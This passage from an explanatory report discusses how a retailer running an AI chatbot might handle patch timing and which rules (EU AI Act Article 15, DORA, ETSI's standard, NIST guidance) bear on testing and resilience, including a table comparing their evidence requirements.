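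Keeping a flaw secret until the patch is ready may help less than it used to. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw before a public patch existed, when he had only a rough idea of what it was about. If a rumour is enough to find a flaw, even a vague advance warning to distributors carries some risk. A single case does not show how often this would work, but it gives maintainers a reason to shorten the time between the first warning and the patch.

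The retailer could aim to install a critical engine patch within 12 hours, since attackers began exploiting LMDeploy's flaw about 12 hours after its disclosure. With the inventory, it can tell in minutes whether it uses the affected version. The short regression tests might take ten minutes and a trial on one of the four servers an hour, which leaves time to wake someone to make the decision. If the patch fails a test, the retailer can switch off the affected feature or block the dangerous requests until it has a patch that passes.

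### Which rules apply to the retailer?

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but only for high-risk AI systems. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of high-risk uses. AI inside medical devices and some other regulated products can also qualify. The retailer's chatbot is probably not high-risk, but it might become so if the retailer let it decide which customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments.

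Even then, the retailer would have some time. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the date Article 15 applies to stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, and set August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. Its preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up the national bodies that assess compliance. A system already on the market by its deadline will fall under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but one intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, either way.

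DORA has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU, with lighter testing rules for the smallest. It does not bind the retailer directly. But if a bank bought the retailer's chatbot service for an important function, the bank might have to include the service in its tests and would remain responsible for the result.

ETSI's standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. ETSI adopted it in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until September 30, 2026, to publish or endorse it. Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also voluntary. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) helps organizations identify, measure and manage risks, and a separate NIST taxonomy describes attacks on machine learning, including attacks on availability.

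### Working defences or only documents?

| Rule or guidance | Evidence from tests | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Yearly tests of systems that support critical or important functions, proof of repair, and live attack tests for selected firms | Test plans, reports and repair plans |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Systems must resist faults and attacks, but the article prescribes no particular test | Accuracy figures in the instructions for use |
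| ETSI's standard | Security tests before release and deployment, and a tested recovery plan | Inventory, audit trail and disclosure policy |
| NIST's framework | Recommends evaluating security and resilience | Recommends recording the results |

DORA has the strictest requirements. Testers must be independent, though they may be employees, and the firm must check that it has fully dealt with every weakness they find. The evidence FMA expects includes detailed reports and proof of repair, so showing that a bank had bought a penetration test and filed the result would not be enough. DORA's examples of tests include performance tests, source code reviews and penetration tests, but FMA explains that a firm need not carry out every test on the list.

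Firms that regulators select must undergo live attack tests at least every three years. After each test, the firm gives the regulator a summary of the findings, its repair plans and documents showing that it conducted the test properly. A firm that uses its own testers must bring in outside testers for every third test, and the largest banks may use only outside testers.

The AI Act is less specific. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. They must also resist attempts by outsiders to change how they work. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale against measures and thresholds set in advance, which the providers largely choose themselves.

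*Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists completed reports of robustness tests under difficult conditions among the evidence it suggests. The guide is an interpretation and does not bind a court. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. The postponement gives the standards bodies more time to address them.

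In ETSI's standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Operators *shall* test a system before they deploy it, limit its permissions to what it needs, and create, test and maintain a recovery plan. They *should* use independent testers and make sure they can restore a known good state. The retailer could therefore meet the standard with its own testers and without the ten-minute limit on undoing a change, although independent testers and the time limit would make the service more reliable.

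Neither Article 15 nor DORA's chapter on testing sets a figure for uptime or response time. If the retailer sold its service to a bank that needed 99.9% availability, the bank would have to put that number in the contract, along with how to measure it and what happens when the retailer misses it.
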